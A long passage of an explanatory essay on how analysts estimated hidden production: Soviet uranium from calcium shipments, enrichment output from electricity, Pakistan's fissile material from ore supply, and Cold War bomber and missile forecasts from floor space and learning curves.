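The plutonium in the last line would be enough for 15 to 36 bombs a year, at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. Most of that range comes from the plutonium yield, which varies by a factor of two, whereas the estimate of uranium metal varies by only a fifth.

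The analysts estimated the number of reactors from the tonnage of metal by analogy with the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which each ran at about 250 megawatts (MW) of heat. Two such reactors would need about 200 tonnes of uranium to fill them and 500 tonnes a year after that. The first year's total of 700 tonnes is within the range that the calcium could supply. Lowenhaupt's section had already concluded, in a report of 1 June 1947, that the calcium appeared to be for two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 MW.

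### Calcium against ore

The same report then argued that the Soviets could not sustain a project of that size. It estimated that they had 514 tonnes of uranium oxide in stock and another 2,200 tonnes of uranium in the ground. By the figures above, that would have supplied two Hanford-type reactors for at most five years.

The ore and calcium estimates still conflicted in mid-1949. The ore estimate was a probable 850 tonnes of uranium and a possible 1,320, both below the 1,500 tonnes that could have been made with the calcium. The analysts accepted the ore figure and lowered their estimate of the programme's size. They assumed either a single 250 MW graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor, and treated any others as within the margin of error.

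Taking the lower of two ceilings is correct if both are sound, but the gap between these two was a sign that the ore figure was too low. Soviet planners knew roughly how much ore they had, and they had little reason to order calcium for nearly twice as much uranium as they could mine. Lowenhaupt writes that it occurred to nobody at the time that the ore estimate might be too low, and he calls the failure hubris. Surplus calcium may have cost Moscow little, since Bitterfeld was a captured factory, and planners sometimes stockpile one input while they search for another. Even so, a large and lasting surplus of calcium should have made the analysts less confident that ore was the bottleneck.

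In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, may have been more comfortable with geological surveys than with reports from spies. The surveys seemed to be hard data, although they predated the war. According to a State Department memo, the estimate of 1 July 1949 assumed accumulated stocks of 1,325 to 2,150 tonnes of uranium oxide and annual production of 570 to 850 tonnes, most of it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It also assumed that the Soviets would exhaust the deposits in Saxony, the main East German source, in about a year.

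Russian documents published since the 1990s make it possible to check the American estimates. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, reports that the Soviets obtained only 101 tonnes of uranium in 1946, of which 62 came from abroad. In 1950 they mined about 2,080 tonnes, more than double the highest annual production that American analysts had estimated a year earlier. The Saxon deposits also did not run out when predicted. For 1951, Soviet planners were organising labour to extract 1,250 tonnes a year from the East German mines.

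The ore estimates were more reasonable when they were first made than they later looked. By January 1947 the Soviets' own surveys had found only about 1,400 tonnes of uranium on Soviet territory. Domestic mines had supplied less than half of the uranium the first small reactor needed, and 100 tonnes of oxide captured in Germany helped fill the gap. Supply then grew about twentyfold in four years, which the analysts did not foresee.

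Part of the explanation is that a geologist's "reserve" depends on what someone is willing to mine. Soviet ore was so poor that in 1946 the main mining organisation in Central Asia dug 18,000 tonnes of it to obtain 7 tonnes of metal. Prisoners did some of the work, and the organisation grew from just under 10,000 people in April 1947 to more than 21,000 in October 1949. Steury notes that five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA reported that the Soviets were developing ways to use low-grade ore but that it could not estimate the scale. The ore limit therefore depended on how much labour Moscow would commit, unlike the calcium coefficient, which was a matter of chemistry.

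### How well the estimates did

The CIA learned in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor had been a 100 MW graphite design. More reactors followed, and by the mid-1950s their combined power was perhaps 700 to 800 MW. The 500 MW inferred from calcium was about two-thirds of this later total, and the 250 MW that the analysts adopted because of the ore was about one-third.

Neither figure describes Soviet capacity at the time of the first test, which was much smaller. The calcium shipments showed how much reactor capacity the Soviets were preparing to run, but not when they would run it. Lowenhaupt thinks a closer reading would have improved the estimate. The designs for one of the Soviet calcium plants mentioned the possibility of doubling its capacity, and nobody in 1949 saw this as a clue to long-term plans. Doubling the estimate would have given 1,000 MW, so the true figure lies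 between the original estimate and the doubled one.

The forecasts of the first test were much less accurate. In October 1946, according to Steury, the CIA's forerunner expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 the CIA doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to President Truman on 6 July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Burr (2009) notes that a CIA paper repeated the 1953 forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion and three days before Truman announced it. The agency's director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date, which was about ten months late, but the most probable date was almost four years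 late.

### Why the date was harder than the scale

A first bomb needs very little material compared with the programme that follows it. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per tonne of uranium, the 8 kilograms for a bomb would come from 20 to 40 tonnes. The reactors need more uranium than that to run, but Ichikawa estimates that the first two, a small experimental reactor and the 100 MW reactor, needed only 150 tonnes of metal in total. At its design capacity, the calcium plant could have made enough calcium for that much metal in three months. The 150 tonnes was also only about a third of the uranium in the oxide that American analysts thought the Soviets already had in June 1947. Even the pessimistic ore estimate therefore gave no reason to rule out a bomb in 1949.

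In a July 1948 memo, the CIA reported that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It therefore raised its forecast of the maximum Soviet stockpile in 1955 to 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. It did not change its forecast of when the first bomb would come.

The June 1947 report based its earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American timeline. It assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942, when the first American experimental reactor started up. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet experimental reactor had in fact started on Christmas Day 1946. Counting from then gives late July 1949, about a month before the real test.

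Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, because the Soviets had help from spies, German scientists and published American reports, and knew that a bomb would work. But at least for the earliest date, the arithmetic suggests that the analysts got the pace about right and only the starting point wrong. This single close match may be luck, since the Soviets also had difficulties that the Americans had not faced. Even so, January 1950 was never a true lower limit, because the analysts calculated it from their best guess for the starting point instead of the earliest plausible one.

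Shortages influenced the CIA's most probable date more than its earliest date. Steury attributes the shift towards 1953 to a belief that Western export controls were holding the Soviets back. After the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant ore estimates based on geology. His criticism applies more to the three years that analysts had added for delays than to the earliest date.

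Analysts were also mistaken about the bottleneck. According to the State Department memo, they concluded in the July 1949 estimate that the Soviets had too little heavy water to make enough plutonium before mid-1951 if they relied only on heavy-water reactors. The analysts did not rule out graphite, but they had not heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor. The Soviets had chosen graphite, as the calcium specification might have suggested, and did not run even a small heavy-water reactor until 1951.

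Changes to the impurity limits the Soviets set for Bitterfeld did provide one good clue about timing. The limits they sent the factory in November 1946 were purely theoretical, calculated from how strongly each impurity absorbs neutrons. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced them with much more realistic ones. The analysts guessed that Soviet physicists had been experimenting with a small model of part of a reactor. Lowenhaupt later realised that the new limits came from a working reactor, which had started less than two months earlier.

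### What the informants supplied

The calcium estimate depended on information from people inside the factory. Analysts used aerial photographs from 1943 to locate and measure the calcium buildings at Bitterfeld, but only after informants had told them what the plant was making. The photographs could not show how pure the metal was or who was buying it. From the beginning, a British source inside the works supplied monthly lists of every box shipped. He also passed on chemical analyses, Soviet requirements and his own explanations. Other engineers took copies of design reports with them when they moved west.

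The informants gave nearly exact figures for both the calcium supply and the share diverted to the bomb programme. Without them, an analyst would have known only that a huge chemical works was operating, and would have had to guess its output from floor space and then guess the programme's share. The resulting estimate could easily have been several times too high or too low.

They did not know what was happening inside the Soviet Union. Distillation at Bitterfeld stopped from July 1948 to August 1949, while the first production reactor was already running. Lowenhaupt's team took this to mean that a Soviet distillation plant had started up, and he still thought so when he wrote his account, but the evidence was little more than rumour. If they were right, the shipping lists no longer covered the whole supply, and a ceiling based on them would have been too low. The Soviets could also have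 switched from calcium to magnesium, as the Americans had, which would have made the lists almost useless. The team spent a great deal of effort investigating that possibility, without result.

A human source can also be caught or deceived. In 1948 British and American officers planned to have the Bitterfeld agent add neutron-absorbing boron to the calcium to spoil the Soviet uranium. He refused to add enough to be effective because he feared discovery, and the Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 ended the scheme. Two Soviet spies, Donald Maclean and Kim Philby, were then working in British posts close to atomic intelligence. If either had learned of the agent, Moscow could have arrested him or falsified the shipping lists he was copying. Lowenhaupt credits the agent's survival to the British officer in charge, who dealt directly with the head of MI6.

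## Ore and electricity as measures of hidden production

Calcium was a good measure of Soviet uranium metal production because chemistry fixes how much calcium the process needs. Physics allows similar calculations for the bomb materials themselves. All the uranium that enters an enrichment plant comes out as product or waste, so an analyst who knows how much went in can calculate the most enriched uranium the plant could have produced. A formula also gives the effort needed to separate the isotopes.

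For each gram of plutonium it produces, a reactor also makes about 3.3 curies of strontium-90 and 3.6 curies of caesium-137 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). Until late 1951, the Soviet plutonium complex near Kyshtym, in the Urals, poured its waste into the Techa river, including about 300,000 curies of each isotope. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* infers from this that the complex had recovered roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium, which agrees with an estimate from the reactors' operating data.

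### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.711 per cent is the useful isotope, uranium-235. It divides this *feed* into a small enriched *product* and a large depleted remainder, the *tails*. Because no atoms disappear, the three concentrations determine how much feed the plant needs:

feed ÷ product = (product concentration − tails concentration) ÷ (feed concentration − tails concentration)

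With product at 90 per cent and tails at 0.3 per cent, each kilogram of product requires 0.897 ÷ 0.00411, or about 218, kilograms of natural uranium.

*Separative work* measures how much sorting the plant does. Physicists give uranium with a concentration x of uranium-235 a value, V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. To find the work, they multiply each mass by its value, add the results for product and tails, and subtract the result for the feed. For one kilogram of product:

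(1 × 1.76) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 separative work units (SWU)

One SWU is the same as one kg SWU, the unit used earlier for North Korea. Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman (2009), in *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, give both results, along with those for other tails:

| Uranium-235 left in tails | Natural uranium per kg of product | Separative work per kg of product |
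|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 424 kg | 154 SWU |
| 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 0.1% | 147 kg | 293 SWU |

Ore and enrichment work can therefore partly replace each other, which the fixed-proportions model does not allow. A country short of ore can cut its ore needs by a third if its plants do 50 per cent more work. This trade-off also means that the two limits together can set a lower ceiling on production than either does alone. Suppose a country has 34 tonnes of natural uranium and 30,000 SWU a year. The ore alone would permit 231 kilograms of enriched uranium, with tails at 0.1 per cent, and the work alone would permit 195 kilograms, with tails at 0.5 per cent. But the plant cannot run at both settings at once, so it can make at most about 155 kilograms.

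### A photograph of the Urals grid

Until the 1960s the Soviet Union enriched nearly all its uranium by *gaseous diffusion*. Compressors force a uranium gas through many porous barriers in turn, and the lighter molecules cross each barrier slightly more often than the heavier ones. The compressors use enormous amounts of electricity. For a given design, output is proportional to power, so the CIA tried to measure how much power the plants used.

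In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how it succeeded. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, showed him a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room for the Urals grid in Sverdlovsk, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had covered the names and meters, the photograph cut off part of the diagram, and Reeves knew of nobody in America or Britain who could read the symbols.

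Reeves began with a long panel in one corner, whose connections matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. From there he followed power lines whose construction the Soviet press had reported. Two other panels had eight and five dots, matching the numbers of generators that British visitors had counted at two power stations in 1957. A Soviet book described a new 102-mile line to Sverdlovsk from a power station in the north, but when Reeves measured that distance from the station, he reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant, instead of Sverdlovsk. In all he used about 140 other sources, most of them Soviet newspapers and journals.

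In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 per cent, about half as much as the American plant at Oak Ridge. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and detailed study of the pictures showed that his figure was only about 10 per cent too high. The second estimate used different evidence from the first, though neither used readings from the plant's own meters.

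Meanwhile, CIA economists were trying to estimate the atomic plants' electricity use by subtracting ordinary consumption from all the electricity generated in the region. A CIA report of 1961 put the generating capacity available in the Urals at about 6,500 MW. A 5 per cent error in a total that size is 325 MW, about a third of the diffusion plant's supply. Reeves largely avoided this problem because some of the lines served only atomic sites. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon showed that the northern line bypassed the nearest industrial city, so its power station supplied only atomic sites.

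### From power to output

The CIA still needed to know how much separative work the plant did with its electricity. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power supplied to Soviet diffusion plants but was very uncertain about the plants' efficiency.

Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011) reconstructs the capacity of each Soviet plant, largely from Russian books and factory histories. For Verkh-Neyvinsk, now called Novouralsk, Podvig estimates 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962. If the plant drew 900 MW all year, it used between 4,400 and 8,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, compared with the usual figure of about 2,400 for American diffusion plants. An analyst who applied the American figure would have calculated 3.3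 million SWU, roughly two to four times Podvig's estimates. Because Soviet machines were no more efficient than American ones, that result would have been a sound upper limit but a poor best estimate.

### The change to centrifuges

Modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh per SWU, roughly a fiftieth of the figure for American diffusion plants. The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk in 1957. Podvig dates the start of the first full-scale plant there to 1964, and Bukharin to 1962. By 1971 the centrifuges at Novouralsk could do 4.88 million SWU a year, compared with 1.3 million for the remaining diffusion plant.

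At 50 kWh each, 4.88 million SWU need an average of only 28 MW. Early Soviet machines may have been less efficient, but even at four times that rate they would have needed about 110 MW, an eighth of what the site had used in 1959 for much less work. An analyst who assumed that 28 MW was supplying a diffusion plant would have calculated about 100,000 SWU, a fiftieth of the true figure. As diffusion machines closed, the same analyst could have mistaken falling demand for electricity for falling production. (Estimates based on data-centre power have a milder form of this problem, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.)

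Using the centrifuge coefficient would have been safer but not much more informative, because at 50 kWh per SWU, 900 MW would permit about 158 million SWU a year, more than six times the combined capacity of all four Russian enrichment plants in 1993. The buildings were little help either, since Soviet engineers installed many of the centrifuges in halls that had previously held diffusion machines.

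American intelligence missed the change to centrifuges. In July 1964 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, judged significant production by centrifuges unlikely, citing the size of the existing diffusion plants. Large diffusion plants run up large electricity bills, which is a good reason to replace them, but the analysts apparently thought that a country with so much capacity would not need another method.

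Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, went home in the 1950s and patented a centrifuge in the West. According to the chief Soviet designer, officials considered the design theirs but kept quiet so that foreigners would keep believing, mistakenly, that the Soviet Union still relied on diffusion.

### Two estimates of the Soviet total

Russia has never declared how much highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union made. Working at Princeton with very little official information, Bukharin estimated 1,430 tonnes in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* (1996). Podvig later estimated 1,250 tonnes, plus or minus 120. The difference of 180 tonnes would be enough for 9,000 warheads at 20 kilograms each.

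Bukharin assumed that capacity grew linearly from zero in 1950 to 8.3 million SWU a year in 1962, and then to 20 million in 1991. Podvig's figures for individual plants add up to only about 4.4 million around 1962. Yet their totals for separative work through the late 1980s are close, at 416 million and 400 million SWU, because Bukharin's capacity figures are higher than Podvig's in the early years and lower later, and the differences mostly cancel. The agreement on the total is therefore weak evidence of how many bombs the Soviet Union could have made in 1962.

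Bukharin and Podvig then subtracted the work used to make fuel for power stations, submarines and foreign customers. This left Bukharin with 291 million SWU for weapons material and Podvig with 264 million. Podvig also assumed that the plants left less uranium-235 in the tails, so each kilogram of weapons material took about 211 SWU instead of 198. Together these differences would put the two estimates more than 180 tonnes apart, but Bukharin narrowed the gap by deducting 3 per cent for processing losses.

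Most of the uncertainty in Podvig's estimate comes from subtracting other uses from the total. He considers the total of 400 million SWU accurate to within 5 per cent, or 20 million. But 20 million is almost 8 per cent of the 264 million left for weapons, and any error in the figures for other uses would add to the uncertainty.

Podvig compared his result with a 1993 statement by the Russian atomic energy minister that the 500 tonnes of uranium Russia was selling to the United States was about 40 per cent of its reserves. That implies reserves of 1,250 tonnes, the same as Podvig's figure. However, the minister was probably describing the remaining stock, which would exclude uranium already consumed in reactors and weapon tests, while Podvig estimated total production.

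He also checked the supply of feed. The Soviets made their weapons uranium mainly from uranium that had already been through a plutonium reactor. By the end of 1988 they had made about 115 tonnes of plutonium, which would have left roughly 280,000 tonnes of used uranium, the amount needed to make 1,250 tonnes of enriched product. Bukharin's figures had matched almost as well: he calculated that 380,000 tonnes of used uranium were available and that enrichment had required 373,000. At least one of these pairs of figures must be wrong, so a match of this kind is weak evidence that the total is right.

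### Pakistan's uranium supply

Uranium ore is probably the bottleneck in Pakistan. International controls have kept the country from importing uranium for weapons, so the programme depends on domestic mines. Pakistan does not publish the mines' output, so Mian and colleagues used international estimates of about 23 tonnes a year for most of the 1980s and 1990s and 40 tonnes a year from 2003.

Pakistan's plutonium reactors and enrichment centrifuges both draw on this uranium. A 50 MW (thermal) reactor at Khushab uses about 13 tonnes a year and makes 11.5 kilograms of plutonium. Three such reactors would need 39 tonnes a year, nearly all the ore. The capacity of Pakistan's centrifuges was unknown, so Mian and colleagues calculated the uranium needed at four possible capacities. They estimated that by 1998 the country had stockpiled about 200 tonnes from years when it mined more than it used.

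| Enrichment capacity per year | Uranium needed for enrichment | Total with three reactors | When the reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 SWU | 17 tonnes | 56 tonnes | about 2024 |
| 30,000 SWU | 34 tonnes | 73 tonnes | 2011 |
| 45,000 SWU | 51 tonnes | 90 tonnes | about 2005 |
| 75,000 SWU | 85 tonnes | 124 tonnes | about 2002 |

All of these totals exceed the limit of 40 tonnes a year. Once the reserve is gone, the centrifuges can process old tails again, but each kilogram of product then takes 500 SWU instead of 193. At 45,000 SWU, annual output would fall from 233 to 90 kilograms. The ore limit therefore makes the unknown centrifuge capacity less important. Capacity differs by a factor of five between the smallest and largest cases, but the projected stocks for 2020 are 2,500 and 6,000 kilograms, a factor of 2.4. The range is narrower partly because all four cases assume the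 same production in earlier years.

Ore supply also helped to test a 2006 estimate by satellite-image analysts that the second Khushab reactor had a power of 1,000 MW or more. Mian and colleagues calculated that the national supply of 40 tonnes a year could fuel only about 150 MW in total. A single 1,000 MW reactor would have needed about 256 tonnes a year. The image analysts later reduced their figure to about 100 MW. Mian and colleagues assumed 50 MW for each of the three reactors, partly because the ore would not support much more, so the close match between demand of 39 tonnes and supply of 40 is not independent evidence for either figure.

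The supply figures are uncertain too. A later international review raised the estimate of Pakistan's uranium production between 1980 and 2003 by 130 tonnes. Mian and colleagues rejected the revision because it included large-scale mining in the 1970s, which Pakistani reports contradicted. The extra uranium, if it existed, would be enough for almost 600 kilograms of weapons material.

By 2012 Pakistan was building a fourth reactor at Khushab (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). If it was the same size as the others, the four would need 52 tonnes of uranium a year before any enrichment, more than Pakistan seemed to have. Either Pakistan had more ore than outsiders thought or it could do more with the ore it had. According to Down To Earth, researchers writing in *Current Science* in 2018 instead took the shortage as evidence that the arsenal had plateaued. American analysts had faced a similar conflict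 in the 1940s, when the Soviets ordered enough calcium to process more uranium than they seemed to have.

In *Assessing Pakistan's Fissile Material Production*, Schalz, Branger and colleagues (2024) simulated the country's reactors and enrichment plants and found that it could not keep making both plutonium and highly enriched uranium if it used its uranium only once. It could continue if it got more from the same ore by enriching uranium recovered from the reactors' spent fuel. Mian and colleagues described a version of this cycle in 2009. Spent fuel from Khushab still contains about 0.62 per cent uranium-235, so 40 tonnes of ore a year could first make 35 kilograms of plutonium and then 140 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Pakistan may have enriched recovered uranium before. Inspectors in Iran and Libya found traces of uranium-236, which forms in reactors, on centrifuge parts from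 Pakistan, although that uranium may have come from China.

Schalz and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2022 Pakistan had 370 to 660 kilograms of plutonium and 3,090 to 5,540 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The uranium range lies within the range Mian and colleagues projected for 2020. Pakistan has not declared either stock, so outsiders cannot yet tell how accurate the estimates are.

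Analysts can also use ore to test estimates based on centrifuges. Lewis and Lair's 2025 figures imply that North Korea can produce 305 to 330 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, which would require 66 to 72 tonnes of natural uranium, or somewhat less if the plants extract more uranium-235 from the feed. If North Korea's mines produce much less and it has no large reserve, ore is its bottleneck and its centrifuges cannot all run at full capacity on fresh uranium.

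### Electricity and unrecorded economies

Economists have used electricity consumption to estimate how much economic activity people hide from tax collectors and statisticians. In 1996 Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda applied the method to former communist countries, where official output had fallen much further than electricity consumption. They assumed that electricity consumption changes roughly in line with total economic activity, recorded and unrecorded, and subtracted official output from the estimated total to find the unrecorded part.

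Suppose a country starts with official output of 100 and unrecorded output of 10. Five years later, official output has fallen to 60, but electricity use has fallen by only 20 per cent. The method gives a total of 88, so unrecorded output is 28, or 32 per cent of the economy. If the country also uses 10 per cent more electricity per unit of output than it did at the start, the total is 80 and the unrecorded part is 20, or 25 per cent. If electricity use per unit had risen by 47 per cent, there would be no unrecorded output.

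The main objection to the method is that it assumes a stable ratio of electricity to output, and there is little reason to expect one in an economy in upheaval. A half-empty factory still needs heat and light, which raises the ratio. The ratio falls when steelworks close, when activity shifts towards street trading and repair work, which use little power, or when higher electricity prices encourage people to save power or switch to other fuels. At Novouralsk, the electricity coefficient changed because one industry replaced its machines. In a national economy, many smaller changes happen at once, and an economist would need to know total output, including the unrecorded part, to measure their combined effect.

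## Aircraft, missiles and shells estimated from floor space, labour and machines

An aircraft factory's output depends on how closely the workers stand, how many shifts they work and how long they have been making the same model. No law of chemistry or physics fixes the floor space needed per aircraft, so an analyst who starts from a building has to apply several coefficients in sequence, and usually has to borrow most of them from factories in their own country.

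### From floor space to units a month

The usual calculation converts floor area into workers, workers into hours, and hours into finished units. The CIA's *Methodology for Estimating Soviet Production Capacity for Standard Cargo Ships* (1960) applies it to shipyards. The analyst divides the floor area by the space one worker needs to get the number of people who can work at once, then multiplies by the share who build ships. The CIA assumed that 60 per cent of these direct workers were on the first shift, 30 per cent on the second and 10 per cent on the third, so dividing the number on the first shift by 0.6 gives the whole direct workforce.

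A hypothetical aircraft plant has 2 million square feet of floor. At 200 square feet per worker, 10,000 people fit on the first shift. If 60 per cent of them build aircraft, the first shift has 6,000 direct workers, and the other two shifts add 4,000. At 160 hours a month each, these direct workers supply 1.6 million hours. If an aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the plant can make 16 a month, but with only the first shift it would make fewer than 10.

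Machine tools set a separate limit. If each aircraft needs 5,000 hours on large milling machines, and the plant has 100 of them each running 400 hours a month, it can make at most 8 aircraft a month. Another 100 machines would double output without more workers, provided they fitted into the existing halls.

"Capacity" also has more than one meaning. It can be a shipyard's maximum rate or its optimum rate, the one with the lowest cost per ship. In the American data in the CIA's study, the maximum was about 1.7 times the optimum. At the maximum rate the yard is crowded and each worker produces about 13 per cent less. Even people with full access to the yards got capacity wrong. In 1921 the British industry could supposedly build 3 million tons a year, but its yards never launched more than 2.1 million. Its capacity was again given as 3 million after the Second World War, but the best post-war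 year up to 1956 produced only 1.5 million. American yards, by contrast, built 11.5 million tons in 1943, far more than anyone had thought they could.

The evidence for floor space could be poor too. In October 1957 analysts estimated that the Moscow factory that built the Bison, a four-engined Soviet jet bomber, had at least 2.8 million square feet of floor space. According to the CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957), they measured most of the roofs on German aerial photographs from 1942. They then added the area of the upper storeys, using prisoners' reports and ground photographs, and 420,000 square feet for three new buildings of unknown purpose. They tentatively linked two of these buildings to the Bison because reports of their construction had arrived at about the same time as reports of the bomber's production.

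### The learning curve

Workers need fewer hours for each aircraft as they gain experience. The standard *learning curve* assumes that labour per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. In the airframe industry the usual figure was 20 per cent, and *An Airframe Production Function*, a study from the RAND Corporation, calls the result the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". The hours for the *n*th aircraft are then

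hours for the first aircraft × n<sup>−0.322</sup>

If the invented plant's first aircraft took 100,000 hours, its progress would look like this, with the same 1.6 million hours of work a month throughout:

| Aircraft number | Hours needed | Share of first | Monthly output at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100% | 16 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 80% | 20 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 64% | 25 |
| 8 | 51,200 | 51% | 31 |
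| 16 | 40,960 | 41% | 39 |

After four doublings of cumulative output, the same workforce makes about 2.4 times as many aircraft. An analyst who assumed that every aircraft took as many labour hours as the first would underestimate output by more than half.

The opposite mistake is to assume learning that has not happened. If labour per aircraft falls by 15 per cent with each doubling of output, the thousandth aircraft would need about 20 per cent of the original labour, compared with 11 per cent on the usual curve. Assuming the faster rate would make the estimate of output more than 80 per cent too high. The curve also describes only labour. If milling machines or metal are the bottleneck, workers who have become faster will spend part of the day waiting.

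An estimate for several factories depends on whether they learn from one another. Johnstone (2024) studies this with cost records for American bombers that several companies built during the Second World War. In the example, a new plant with an identical workforce would make 39 aircraft a month if it inherited all the first plant's experience, but 16 if it inherited none. The CIA had to allow for such differences in experience when it compared Soviet and American aircraft prices to estimate the cost of the Soviet forces. According to the CIA's *Ruble-Dollar Ratio for Soviet Aircraft*, two plants' prices are comparable only when both plants have produced the same number of units.

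### The bomber gap

The Bison first appeared in public at a Moscow parade in 1954. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that at an air display in 1955, what seem to have been the same ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because an air force can usually fly only part of its fleet on any one day, analysts inferred that there might be 40. Probably only those ten existed.

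Analysts then had to guess how fast production would grow, and by 1956 the CIA was relying increasingly on the American aircraft industry's postwar experience to do so. In July of that year, the CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) put the number of Bisons at 27 by the end of 1955 and 56 by the end of June 1956, which implies 29 in six months. Evidence that arrived too late to be included suggested that the factory had built fewer than 10 in that time, and no more than about 35 in all.

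The long-range forecasts were less accurate. In 1956 the intelligence agencies jointly predicted about 800 heavy bombers in service by mid-1960, counting both the Bison and the turboprop Bear. A White House paper, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, compares the next two annual forecasts, which also included tanker aircraft.

| Year of forecast | Heavy bombers expected in 1960 | Expected in 1962 |
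|---|---|---|
| 1956 | about 800 | – |
| 1957 | 400–600 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–200 | 200–300 |

The Army thought the 1957 figures were too high, the Navy preferred the bottom of the range, and the Air Force argued that the figures should cover only bombers, with tankers added on top.

For mid-1962, the CIA estimated that 170 to 200 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers were in service and believed that production had ended. Even this estimate may have been slightly too high, because it included 100 to 120 Bisons and, according to the agency's later history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100.

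Direct observation corrected the forecasts. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons. Analysts also tracked deliveries from the factories to bomber units. In May 1957 they believed that 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears were in service, compared with forecasts of 90 and 130 for that summer, according to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). They concluded that the programme had again fallen behind the forecast, which put the figure of 800 for 1960 in doubt.

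### Capacity and intention

The forecast of 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960 was probably not far above what Soviet industry could have built. The CIA estimated that in 1955 Soviet factories made 300 Badgers, a medium bomber without the range for a return trip to most of the United States. With spare parts, these came to 15 million pounds of airframe, as much as in about 130 Bison heavy bombers. To meet the forecast, the Soviet Union would have had to build about 175 heavy bombers a year. Airframe weight is a crude measure, and factories cannot simply switch from one bomber to another, but much of the change seems feasible over four years.

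The larger error was about what Moscow wanted. A joint estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA's history, forecast Soviet forces partly from "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". The estimate assumed that Moscow would feel obliged to strengthen its ability to attack the United States and would have to rely mainly on aircraft until 1959. It therefore expected a great effort on long-range bombers. It warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, and they did. The Soviet air force had never shown much interest in heavy bombers and was apparently never satisfied with the Bison. The CIA estimated that in 1960 the factory was still making slightly fewer than two Bisons a month.

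A better floor-space figure would not have revealed any of this, and might even have made the forecast more persuasive, because a large factory is consistent with a plan for either 800 bombers or 100.

### The missile gap

Concern moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after August 1957, when the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) calls the Soviet missile programme the most elusive problem of the CIA's first 20 years of strategic research. The 1958 joint estimate allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs in 1962, or possibly as early as 1961.

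According to a popular account, We Are The Mighty's *This flawed government report triggered nuclear panic in Cold War*, the scientists Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner tried to estimate from Soviet factory space how many rockets the country could build in a year. They did not know how much of that space was used for rockets, so they could only arrive at a very high upper limit.

The agencies also calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need. The CIA's estimate of February 1960 has one annex on the number required to hit American bomber and missile bases and cities, and another on the factories, launch sites, staff and money involved. Even if such calculations show that a large force would be useful and affordable, a government may decide not to build one.

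Two months later, in an April 1960 review, the CIA looked for the factory. It identified the research centre near Moscow that had probably built the test missiles, but found no plant making ICBMs in series and no direct evidence for the estimated size or pace of the programme. It still concluded that most of the available information was consistent with the estimated timing. This was weak support, because the same information was probably also consistent with a much smaller programme.

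In a January 1961 speech to Congress quoted by Weapons and Warfare, President Eisenhower said that the bomber gap had been "always a fiction" and that the missile gap looked like another. Satellite photographs soon supported him. In September 1961 the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, and the true number was probably lower. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, so Moscow built only a handful of launch pads for it and waited for better designs. By the autumn of 1962 it had a few dozen ICBMs rather than 500.

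### German tanks counted by serial number

During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German output from the numbers stamped on the products themselves. If a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the enemy captures a random sample, the highest number seen indicates the total. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives the standard formula:

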